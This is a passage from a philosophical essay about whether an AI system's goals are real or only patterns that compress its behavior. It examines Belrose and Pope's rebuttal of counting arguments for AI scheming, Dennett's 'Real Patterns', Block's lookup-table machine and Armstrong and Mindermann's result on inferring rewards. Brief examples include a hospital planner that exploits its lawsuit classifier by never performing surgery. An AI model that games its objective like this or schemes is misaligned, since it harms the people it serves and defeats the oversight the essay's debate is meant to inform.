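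A calculation supports them. The system can choose only from the N plans the language model proposes, so no plan can be more than N times as likely to be chosen as to appear in a single proposal. If N is 1,000, knowing the classifier's scores saves at most log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, in describing the chosen plan. A detailed plan might take 500 bits to describe using the language model alone. Knowing the inner objective then saves at most 2 percent of those bits, and most of the compression comes from the description "it plans as this language model would."

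Belrose and Pope expect that raising N would lead the system to plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery, rather than to cunning schemes to avoid lawsuits. Plans to blackmail the hospital's managers would not get extreme scores, because they lack the simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the training data.

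The example is good evidence that an inner objective can be a poor summary of behavior, but it does not help the three-premise argument. If an engineer replaced the classifier with one that estimates cost, the system would choose different plans, so the lawsuit score is an operative objective. The fitted objective is something else, perhaps "provide ordinary care with somewhat less legal risk". The hospital planner therefore has the gap between fitted and operative objectives that the argument is supposed to remove.

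Belrose and Pope could reply that the score should not be called the system's goal. That would settle the terminology, but their own prediction about large N depends on knowing about the score. Someone who had seen only the sensible plans the system chose at N = 10, and had fitted an objective to them, would have no reason to expect that a large N would lead to a spotless operating room where no surgery takes place.

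### Fodor's frog

Belrose and Pope take another example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where most small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so natural selection seems unable to favor either aim. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks Fodor's mistake was to assume that the frog has a perfectly precise aim. In their view, representations are always fuzzy because people abstract them from regularities in behavior. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

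The frog example raises two problems. Suppose two frogs have identical records in the wild, but when an experimenter throws black pellets at them, one snaps at the pellets and the other ignores them. The frogs were different all along, and the difference is not due to any fuzziness about their goals. If both snap, the question remains whether they aim at dots, or aim at flies and mistake the pellets for flies. That question plausibly has no precise answer.

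In a comment on the essay, David Mathers pointed out that an imprecise representation can still be physically real. A combination of firing neurons might make the frog snap even if nothing determines whether the firing represents flies or black dots. Belrose and Pope introduced goal realism partly through the idea of a slot whose contents one could modify, and the frog example doesn't refute that idea. If altering the neurons changed what the frog snapped at, they would be part of an operative objective with imprecise content.

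### Every possible scenario

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope support reductionism with the claim that "goals supervene on behavior". They explain that this means an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior changes "in some possible scenario".

These possible scenarios include far more than anyone has observed. Suppose the delivery robot passes 20 junctions with two possible turns at each, and its charger could stand at any of 1,000 corners. A policy covering every charger position has to specify 20,000 turns. A record from a month in which the charger never moved can reveal at most 20 of them. "Reach the charger" and "reach the corner" both fill in the other 19,980, but in different ways, and we can't tell from the record which is right. This is consistent with the supervenience claim, since the two goals lead to different behavior in some scenario.

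Elsewhere in the essay, Belrose and Pope count it as a strength of reductionism that it turns questions about goals into questions about behavior "observable in the training data". That doesn't follow from the footnote. They partly acknowledge the problem by listing as an open question which patterns of behavior will become more influential in unfamiliar situations. But people often ask about goals because they want to answer that question. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes arguments about AI risk as predictions that a system which behaves one way in training will behave in another, disturbing way after deployment, and notes that people usually support such predictions by reasoning about the system's goals.

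The philosophical behaviorists of the last century also looked beyond observed behavior. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behavior*, describes logical behaviorism as the doctrine that mental events are constructions out of "actual and possible behaviour events". *What Psychological States Are Not* describes varieties of behaviorism on which two organisms are in the same psychological state if and only if certain of their behaviors or behavioral dispositions are the same. A disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Even a strict behaviorist could therefore say that an observer with a month's record of the robot's behavior was wrong about its goal.

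The dispositions also depend on the robot's beliefs, not just its goal. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block repeats an older objection to behaviorism, that wanting something can't be a disposition to do whatever leads to it, because the agent may not know what does. For example, a robot with an outdated map may turn away from a charger it is trying to reach. Anyone who fits an objective to all of a robot's dispositions therefore has to fit its beliefs at the same time.

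Supervenience does not show that goals are nothing beyond behavior. Suppose that every disease produced distinctive symptoms in at least one possible patient. Any two diseases would then differ in their possible symptoms, but a disease would still be a cause of its symptoms rather than a way of classifying them. Belrose and Pope admit that their argument is not airtight, since a reductionist might reduce goals directly to brain states. They still take supervenience to indicate that behavior is the lower level, but the disease example shows that it is only weak evidence for this.

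They add that a change of goal would have no practical consequences if it didn't alter behavior in any scenario. Whether this is true depends on which scenarios count. Wherever the charger stands, the robot that stores its charger's signal could act just like one that has a sensor for the charger's position and a table of all 20,000 turns. But an engineer can direct the first robot to a different charger by changing one item in memory, whereas changing one entry in the second robot's table alters a single turn. If such changes count as scenarios, the robots' "behavior" already includes facts about their mechanisms. If they don't count, two systems can behave alike in every scenario and still differ in a way that has practical consequences.

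### Three gaps

The word "behavior" has to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If it means the recorded behavior, the argument is valid but premise 1 is hard to believe. The robot's goals would depend on when the observer stopped taking notes, and two observers with different notes could both be right about goals that conflict. If it means everything the robot would do in any situation, premise 1 is more plausible, but nobody has the data needed to find the fitted objective, and an objective fitted to the record might be the wrong one.

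The argument therefore can't close the gap between an objective that fits a sample of a system's behavior and one that fits all of its dispositions. The maze agents trained with red doors are an example of this gap. Perfect inverse reinforcement learning could tell the door-seeker from the red-seeker if "perfect" includes tests in mazes with blue doors, but a claim about what goals ultimately are can't replace those tests.

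An objective fitted to everything a system would do might still leave out how the system does it. The argument could close this gap between dispositions and mechanism. If its premises hold and "behavior" covers all dispositions, systems that would act alike in every situation have the same goals, whatever is inside them.

But the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, which the other side denies. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defines psychologism as the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this doctrine, two systems could share all their actual and potential behavior and still differ in whether they are intelligent, a possibility that philosophers usually illustrate with a giant lookup table. Someone who holds a similar view about goals will reject premise 3, so a defender needs separate reasons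 for it.

Several goals can compress the same behavior equally well, in which case premise 2 does not pick out a single fitted objective. If the goals yield the same predictions about everything the system would do, premise 3 implies that an observer can choose any of them without being mistaken, so the question of which goal is real no longer arises. If they match only on the recorded behavior, they may still lead to different predictions, and at most one set of predictions can be entirely right.

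Premise 3 also doesn't guarantee that the fitted objective is a goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard treat goal-directedness as only a matter of how well a model fits, and they suggest that researchers question the assumption that internal goals cause the observed behavior. Someone could agree with this and still deny that a good fit shows that a system really has the goal. That person would have no hidden objective to look for, but would reject premise 1.

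### What the replies to Belrose and Pope dispute

Many replies to the essay concern only the counting argument. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks that someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should consider it quite likely that he went to a Chinese restaurant, even though counting isn't rigorous. Evan Hubinger objected that the essay makes a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity and counting. If these objections are right, scheming is more worrying, but they don't show that goals are more than patterns.

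Belrose explained in the discussion that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who might use Huemer's proposal to rescue the counting argument. Readers who had already given up that argument didn't need it. The claims about goals and the claims about counting can therefore be judged separately. A later reviewer of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the forum LessWrong valued the point about generalization but called the attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism".

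Carlsmith raised one objection about goals themselves. He buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the ticket serves it. He worried that reductionism can't capture this kind of explanation. A reductionist can reply that buying the ticket, looking up hotels in New York and talking about the trip are all parts of one pattern. But that reply leaves out the fact that he would buy a different ticket if the represented destination were Chicago. The representation is therefore a clear case of an operative objective, though the example doesn't show that every system with a compressible pattern has one.

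Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought the dispute mattered much less. He argued that people will deliberately build AI systems that robustly pursue goals, and that some of those goals will differ from what the designers intended. Accepting this doesn't require a strong form of goal realism, because a reductionist can also say that an AI system wants something. Belrose answered that the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. Barnett's point is persuasive as far as prediction goes, because if reductionists and realists expect the same behavior in the same new situations, their disagreement makes little practical difference. It matters when they disagree about whether looking inside a system could improve those expectations.

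Mathers also questioned Belrose and Pope's grouping of Dennett with Rosenberg and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland as reductionists. Belrose and Pope note that Rosenberg and the Churchlands deny that mental states are truly about anything. Mathers objected that, taken literally, this denial would mean that nobody has ever thought about going out to buy milk. He distinguished it from the view that mental states are real and consist in behavioral dispositions. Only the second view is compatible with the three-premise argument, because if no state is about anything, then no system has a goal, however much an attribution compresses its behavior.

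### Was Dennett a behaviorist?

Others object that Dennett was not a behaviorist. He criticized the psychologist B. F. Skinner for rejecting mental explanations, and he expected a complete theory of behavior to describe what happens inside the head. If his views don't support the argument, it loses its best-known authority.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) explains why he leans toward "logical behaviorism". He compares beliefs with magnets, which could be defined either as things that attract iron or as things whose atoms are aligned in a certain way. Physicists care about the deep regularity that connects the two, and he thinks that if they ever found one without the other, what to call it would be the least of their worries. Psychology likewise starts from behavior that people can already predict by talking about beliefs and desires, then looks for a theory of the "innards" that accounts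 for it. Dennett still agrees with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, and says that "There has to be structure".

Dennett also considered two people, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who recognize faces by entirely different methods. Experiments would probably reveal faces that only one of them can recognize, so they would not have all the same beliefs. If no experiment could tell them apart, he would regard the difference in method as interesting physiology but too fine-grained to count as psychology.

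The same reasoning applies to the delivery robots. The robot that stores a signal and the one that stores map coordinates have different goals, because moving the charger makes them behave differently. The robot with the complete table of 20,000 turns has the same goal as the one that stores a signal, as long as no ordinary experiment can tell them apart. Dennett therefore supports closing the gap between dispositions and mechanism, but not the idea that a record of past behavior settles what a system's goals are.

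Dennett had illustrated this attitude to mechanism in *Real Patterns* with a second set of dot pictures. He began with black dots scattered around five centers, so that the bars had blurred edges. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave them all the majority color, which sharpened the bars until they looked much like the bar code. No step printed ten black dots and then ten white ones. He admitted that close inspection could distinguish the two kinds of picture, but thought it could be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code.

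### Does a predictive pattern have causal power?

*Real Patterns* says in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has "ipso facto discovered a causal power", meaning a difference in the world that makes a further difference. Experimenters can test for such a power by manipulating variables. Dennett was replying to some readers of a draft who had concluded that beliefs, on his view, have no effects. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more New Yorkers understand it, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing the color of its letters. Beliefs are the best level at which to predict and explain this effect.

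If this is right, a fitted goal might also be operative, which would close the gap. But a pattern in a passive record can be predictive without being a causal power. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Likewise, "it is trying to reach the charger" predicts every trip of the robot that stores the corner's coordinates, but moving the charger would not change that robot's route. The footnote is therefore true only of patterns that also correctly predict the effects of interventions. Dennett's reference to manipulating variables suggests that he meant patterns of this kind.

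If the robot follows its charger wherever an experimenter puts it, the goal passes that test, and the charger's position is a cause of the route. This doesn't show that the goal is an operative objective, because testing for one requires changing something inside the system, and moving a charger or rewriting a sign changes something outside it. The robot with the complete table would also follow the charger, although its memory holds only turns.

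A defender could reply that this requirement for something inside the system is too narrow. Dennett compares rules of thought with the principles of aerodynamics, which birds' wings conform to without containing any statement of them. Reshaping a wing still changes how the bird flies. An objective could similarly be spread over many parts of a system and still help produce its behavior. The definition of an operative objective allows this, since it doesn't require the objective to be located in a single part.

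It must, however, exclude one kind of change. An engineer could make the robot with the table seek a different charger by rewriting its turn for each position the charger might take. If that counted as changing an objective, every fitted objective would be operative, including the bottle cap's, because one can always replace a system's behavior directly. A more useful test is whether a change makes the system pursue a different goal without specifying each new response or impairing its other abilities. Replacing the stored signal passes this test because the robot's planner works out the new turns.

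## Several goals can compress the same behavior equally well

The three-premise argument assumes that one attribution compresses a system's behavior best, but Dennett thought that two could do equally well. Later in *Real Patterns*, he returns to Brown and Jones, who now bet on what a woman named Ella will do. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ on some points, so the two men sometimes make opposite bets. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

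Suppose that she does. Dennett thinks this need not mean that Brown understood her better, since both men had allowed for some errors. Jones attributes this one to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. If both men win some of the disputed bets, and no pattern in the wins would help either improve his account, then no deeper fact determines which account describes what Ella really believes and wants. Her last few seconds would contain evidence for Brown's prediction, but finding it would require giving up the intentional stance and studying the details that both men had agreed to ignore. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for example if defending it requires claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

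Suppose Ella makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and each man predicts 900 of them correctly. Their predictions differ on 100 choices, and each is right on 50 of those. With either account, a sender needs another 469 bits to specify the choices. If the two accounts take equally long to state, the compression criterion does not favor either one.

However, a sender could also use both accounts. On the 100 disputed choices, the two accounts are right equally often, so stating those choices takes 100 bits. On the other 900, both men are wrong only 50 times, and stating those choices takes about 279 bits. The total is 379 bits, which is 90 fewer than with one account. Stating a second account of a whole person would take far more than 90 bits, but that number is fixed, while the saving grows with the record. So over a long enough record, the combined description is shorter than either man's. This is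 awkward for anyone who identifies Ella's goals with those in the shortest description, because the combined one contains two sets of goals that conflict. It doesn't refute Dennett, who never said that only the shortest description is real.

### Two temperature scales

Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Nobody thinks temperature is unreal because it can be measured on both. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes a similar example about value. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three alternatives, −17, −2 and 13 represent it equally well. Each number in the second set is 15 times the corresponding number in the first, minus 32. Someone who maximizes expected utility would make the same choices with either set, including choices between gambles.

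Dennett calls the comparison with temperature flawed because no formula converts Brown's prediction into Jones's. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) separates indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about what is true, and examines whether both have an equivalent in measurement. Brown and Jones disagree about what is true, while two correct thermometers never do.

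Davidson and Dennett were both developing an idea of W. V. Quine's. Quine imagined a translator who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears and could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he thought that nothing objective makes one translation right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation remains open even after we settle on a complete theory of the physical world. Similarly, a tie between two accounts of Ella's goals may show only that the gamblers lack evidence. It shows that there is no fact about what she wants only if nothing else, such as the state of her brain, could break the tie.

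### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Brown and Jones have a limited record, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that remains however many situations an observer studies. They assume the observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, and so has nothing left to predict. The observer wants to divide the policy into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The other is a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

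For every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One example is the planner that outputs π whatever the reward. So without some assumption about the planner, behavior doesn't rule out any reward function.

Take a woman who always chooses tea over coffee.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
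| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea | Neither more than the other |

All three pairs predict her choices perfectly, but a friend who wanted to please her would need to know which was right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with physics. Someone could propose that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favor one theory over the other, but physicists would make the same predictions with either, so the choice matters little. But preferences that predict the same behavior can lead to vastly different results if someone builds an AI to satisfy them.

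A helper can't avoid the problem by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. If rewards can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, serving the wrong drink can cause a loss of 2. A helper who chooses by tossing a coin reduces the greatest expected loss to 1, which is the lowest achievable.

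### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

The compression criterion suggests choosing the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. From any compatible pair, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, another short program can build a "degenerate" pair, such as a planner that ignores its reward together with a reward of zero. A second degenerate pair gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If these steps add at most c bits, then

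K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

The second degenerate pair contains the bottle cap's trivial objective, which takes about as many bits to state as the policy. If a compact goal generates the whole policy, the policy has a short description too, and the trivial objective can be stated briefly using that description. The trivial objective is therefore less harmless than it seemed when a real goal was assumed to be more compact.

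Suppose the woman chooses between every pair of eight drinks, always following a fixed ranking. Listing her 28 choices takes 28 bits. Stating the ranking takes 15.3 bits, and one more bit can specify whether she takes the higher-ranked or lower-ranked drink, for a total of 16.3. A planner that ignores its reward can contain the same ranking and rule. If the instruction to ignore the reward takes 3 bits, this description takes 19.3 bits, so it also compresses her choices, but it attributes no goal to her.

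A believer in goals can fairly object that this planner has a goal hidden inside it, like the device programs that contained a planner. That objection is much weaker against the reversed pair, which turns the ranking upside down and says that she takes the lower drink. This description also takes 16.3 bits, but it implies that she gets what she likes least every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so (−p, −R) always yields the same policy as (p, R), and its complexity differs by at most c bits. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gave equal scores to a mouse that seeks cheese and one that avoids it, but one extra bit could separate them because they behave differently. No record of behavior can separate a mouse that wants cheese from one that hates it but always fails to avoid it, because their behavior is identical.

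Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. Penalizing slow programs doesn't disadvantage the planner that ignores its reward, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest can divide the complexity in whatever proportion is needed to satisfy the rule.

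They also conjecture something stronger, that the pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that an account of human bias needs many exact numbers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. This reason is weak by itself, because any complete description of what people pay has to include those numbers, whether or not it calls the effect a bias. Their better reason is that judgments about which choices are mistakes vary between cultures and individuals, and even one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging, which the policy alone does not supply. Even if the conjecture is false,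 the proven near-tie means that simplicity cannot single out one goal.

### Changing the language changes the winner

The size of c depends on the observer's programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a language could encode the reasonable pair as the single symbol "0" and give every other pair an extremely long encoding. They exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, but note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large, and if it is 500 bits, the theorem can't establish which of two 10-bit goals is simpler.

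Much smaller differences between languages can reverse a ranking. The delivery robot made 90 of its 100 turns toward the corner where its charger stands. A surveyor's language has a 10-bit name for each corner and a 3-bit phrase meaning "the device standing at". A technician's language has a 4-bit name for each of 16 devices and a 3-bit phrase meaning "the present location of". Stating the turns and the percentage takes 53.5 bits in either language.

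| Goal | Total in the surveyor's language | Total in the technician's language |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 53.5 + 10 = 63.5 bits | 53.5 + 7 = 60.5 bits |
| Reach the charger | 53.5 + 13 = 66.5 bits | 53.5 + 4 = 57.5 bits |

In both languages, both goals compress the robot's behavior better than the plain list or the table of usual turns does. But if only the best compression counts, the surveyor would conclude that the robot wants the corner, and the technician would conclude that it wants the charger.

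Watching longer won't bring these two observers to agree, though it could for the observers of the 20-turn record. Both goals predict the same turns while the charger stays put, so each observer's 3-bit preference remains after a million trips. Moving the charger could settle the matter. Under the 90 percent rule, each turn on which the goals' predictions differ shifts the comparison by log2 9, or about 3.2 bits, so one such turn would outweigh either observer's preference. No experiment of this kind can separate a pair from its negative, because the two predict the same choice in every situation.

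### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

In the planner-reward framework, the observer knows the environment the person is in. McGregor and colleagues also let the observer choose which environment the system believes it is in, which allows more interpretations. They define a goal as an event that the system wants to happen at least once. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy makes that event as likely as possible in the environment the observer chose.

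Every system, even one that acts at random, has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, the system can be interpreted as believing that nothing it does affects its success, which makes any action optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some goal and beliefs, and that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. A random policy is equivalent to choosing at random among other policies, so its chance of success is an average of theirs, and at least one of them must do at least as well.

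A policy usually has many such interpretations. Classical decision theory starts from a person's preferences between gambles, which determine utilities uniquely apart from simple rescalings like Davidson's. But McGregor and colleagues start from behavior alone, and note that the interpretations of one policy can be "of very different character".

One of their examples can be adapted to a shipwrecked sailor who wants at least one ship to notice him. He has sent a radio message that had a 90 percent chance of getting through, but can't tell whether it did. If a ship received it, waving a flag would attract its attention again. If not, only a flare would help. He fires the flare, because being noticed a second time is worth nothing to him. One observer says the sailor is certain the message failed. Another says the sailor thinks it probably got through but acts on the only possibility in which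 he still has something to gain. Both interpretations make the same actions optimal from then on, and neither is contrived or obviously longer to state, so counting bits probably wouldn't favor either one.

Random behavior can reveal more if the observer knows the system's limitations. McGregor and colleagues consider a driver with no memory who passes an endless series of identical exits and wants to leave the motorway at the second. If he turns off at each exit with probability q, he succeeds with probability (1 − q)q, which is highest when q is 1/2. This random policy is uniquely optimal for drivers without memory. But the observer has to assume that the driver can't remember, which is an assumption about the planner rather than the goal.

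These results led McGregor and colleagues to question whether Orseau and colleagues' way of distinguishing agents from non-agents can work even in principle, since behavior that is uniquely optimal for some task has no special detectable feature beyond being deterministic. They don't regard the many interpretations as a defect, because they think people choose both whether and how to take the intentional stance. Their doubt is most persuasive if all interpretations get equal weight. Counting bits would exclude the most contrived ones, but it would often leave several goals or sets of beliefs for the same agent.

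### The price of a single real goal

Dennett accepts the indeterminacy. For him, Brown's pattern and Jones's are both real, and an observer chooses between them on practical grounds. This fits a criterion on which any goal that compresses the behavior is real, but it doesn't help someone who wants Ella to have one real set of goals. It also faces an objection like one made against Quine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine's critics object that if nothing determines what speakers mean, then speakers don't know what they mean. Similarly, if no fact settles whether Ella intends to kill herself, she can't know whether she does. Most people would treat her as the best authority on that question, and it is hard to believe that she and a doctor who asks her are only choosing between convenient descriptions.

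Another response is to fix the planner by assumption. If the woman takes whichever drink she values more, her choices reveal her ranking, and the reversed ranking is ruled out. The intentional stance supports this assumption because it treats a system as rational by definition, so a woman who craves coffee and infallibly orders tea is arguably not a possible case. Engineers already think this way. If a program always selects the option with the lowest number, they call the number a cost and say that the program aims to minimize it. On this view, adding a minus sign only changes the notation, as Davidson thought switching temperature scales does, and the most dramatic part of the theorem loses much of its force.

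Partial irrationality is harder to exclude. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. This person may want it, or may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. An observer who allows for such mistakes could also infer that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since anyone who tried it would then behave as if they wanted it. Both interpretations treat people as mostly rational but differ on which behavior is a mistake.

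Many researchers assume that people choose better options more often, with random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong, because human errors are systematic, and an observer who expects only random ones will mistake a repeated error for a preference. They think people agree about one another's motives because they share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. An analyst can build such assumptions into the code, for example by making "takes the lower reward" 20 bits longer to state. The shortest description may then contain a single goal, but it is shortest partly because of what the analyst already believed about goals. This is a serious problem for the view that compression makes a goal real, because two analysts with different assumptions would give the same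 person different real goals.

The remaining response is to use evidence other than behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting as if he held it. Alice calls. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want to flatter him by letting him win. Here, one reward function is exactly the negative of the other. Someone who could read the program Alice runs could tell which motive she has. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she wants to let him win.

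The two programs don't have the same policy, which makes the example less decisive. If Alice had strong cards and Bob looked nervous, the first program would call and the second would fold, so an observer could eventually distinguish them by watching more hands. The example shows that reading the code can replace a long record, but it doesn't show that reading the code can separate two pairs with identical policies. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that the reader has to know that a variable labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels, and working out what each state represents requires further interpretation. If that can be done, Alice may have one real goal after all. But what makes it hers would then include how she arrives at her choices, and a constitutive criterion that counts only the bits needed to describe behavior leaves this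 out.

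## The objection that compression ignores mechanism

The delivery robot that plans its route and the one with a complete table of 20,000 turns act alike in every situation, so the compression criterion must attribute the same goals to both. Critics object that only the planner works out how to reach the charger, while the table robot looks up an answer that an engineer worked out beforehand. They think this difference determines whether a robot has a goal at all.

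### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known example of this kind is a talking machine that Block described in 1981. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two people always answers sensibly. To keep the answers consistent, they might imagine what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It has a sensible answer to anything the judge could type, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

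Suppose that Aunt Bertha is always trying to borrow money. Attributing this goal shortens the description of what the machine prints as much as the description of what she types. But if the machine has no thoughts, it presumably doesn't want a loan. The example counts against premise 3 of the three-premise argument, that there is no further fact about which goals a system has, because how the machine produces its sentences is such a fact. It also counts against half of premise 1, that a system has a goal if attributing the goal compresses its behavior.

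Block's conclusion about intelligence may not extend to goals. Many people who deny that a thermostat thinks would still say that it aims at a temperature, so a defender could agree with Block that the machine lacks intelligence and still say that it has goals. But this works only for goals that don't require thought, and wanting a loan seems to require some thoughts about money.

Block also denies that he is favoring creatures like us. If we met Martians who behaved as people do but had quite different psychological mechanisms, he would count them as intelligent. His argument requires only that one kind of processing is not enough for intelligence. Critics of the compression criterion can likewise accept that systems with many different mechanisms have goals, while denying that a bare lookup table does.

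### A body under remote control

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a related case in *Sense and Content* (1983). Martians use a computer to control a human-looking body by radio. The computer stores what a typical person would do after every possible history of stimulation, so the body acts as if it had ordinary beliefs and desires.

Putting the controller outside the body raises the question of whose goals these are, especially if a live operator replaces the stored answers. Block makes a similar comparison with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. The goal that compresses the body's behavior is then real, but it belongs to the operator. This is a different problem for premise 1, which assigns a goal to whatever system's behavior the goal compresses.

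A company could actually run a delivery robot this way. A defender of the compression test can reply that the goal belongs to the system made up of the robot and its operator. That seems right, but a record of the robot's turns doesn't show where that system ends. To find out, someone has to trace the radio link, which is part of the mechanism.

In another of Block's examples, reportedly a true story, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves on the other's board. To either opponent, he seems to be trying to win, and attributing that goal to him compresses a record of his moves. But anyone who watches both boards can see that he is copying, and can work out his moves from the grandmasters' moves with no further bits. The shortest description of both games therefore includes copying but not a goal of winning, so the criterion gives the right answer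 when the record covers both boards. This counts in the criterion's favor because many shortcuts show up somewhere in behavior, although Block designed his talking machine so that its shortcut never would.

### How large the table would be

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the talking machine. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives

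(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations,

while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The machine could instead store a tree with a single answer to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but the tree would still have about 10^750 branches.

Tables for simple goals are much smaller. The delivery robot's 20,000 turns fit in a 2.5-kilobyte table that any engineer could build. But the table grows quickly if the robot must handle more kinds of situation. If any of 40 streets might be closed and the table has separate entries for each combination of closures, it takes 20,000 × 2^40 bits, or about 2.7 petabytes. With 300 streets it would need about 4 × 10^94 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

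A robot that handled all those closures could not be using a plain table. Its program and memory would be far shorter than a list of everything it would do, so they would have to use some regularity in its behavior. For flexible systems, the size of such a list is a good reason to think that compressible behavior comes from a mechanism that itself does some compressing. But the regularity that the mechanism uses need not be the goal an observer has in mind. The robot might follow a few rules about closed streets that nearly always get it to the charger. Similarly, the hospital planner minimized a lawsuit score, although that score summarized its behavior badly.

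Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviorists were offering an account of what intelligence is. He adds that it might even be physically possible, since its tapes could fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Even if the laws of physics rule this out, the laws of human psychology do not. Limiting the vocabulary to 850 words or imitating an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening would shrink the list, but Block admits that such reductions only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

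His main answer is correct for the constitutive version of the criterion. Even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys, having a heart would not be the same thing as having kidneys, and an imaginary animal with only one of them is enough to show this. Someone who says that having a goal is just behaving in a compressible way is likewise saying what a goal is, and has to accept what this implies about a table that could never exist. On the evidential version, the size of the table is a good reply. An observer who treats compression as a sign of an operative objective needs the sign to be reliable only among systems that exist, and a machine with 10^750 branches could not be one of them.

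A defender of the constitutive version can also accept that the machine wants a loan. People have never met such a machine, so their intuitions about it may be a poor guide. Block concedes that intuitions about creatures with strange insides are easy to manipulate, but he thinks this one is sound because it comes from seeing how simple the machine's processing is.

In 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing instead that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes the dispute, because it sets a condition on how the system works inside. He also thought the condition was hard to state. Some version of his machine may meet it if a method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human brains may not meet it if the method has to avoid the explosion altogether.

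### Rational order without rules

Dennett thinks Fodor's realism errs in the other direction, because Fodor expects the mechanism to contain the pattern that observers see in behavior. In Fodor's view, a hidden process in the brain follows the pattern exactly, and slips and other disturbances then blur it. The program that produced frames A to F worked this way, but the one that sharpened blurred bars in Dennett's second set of pictures did not.

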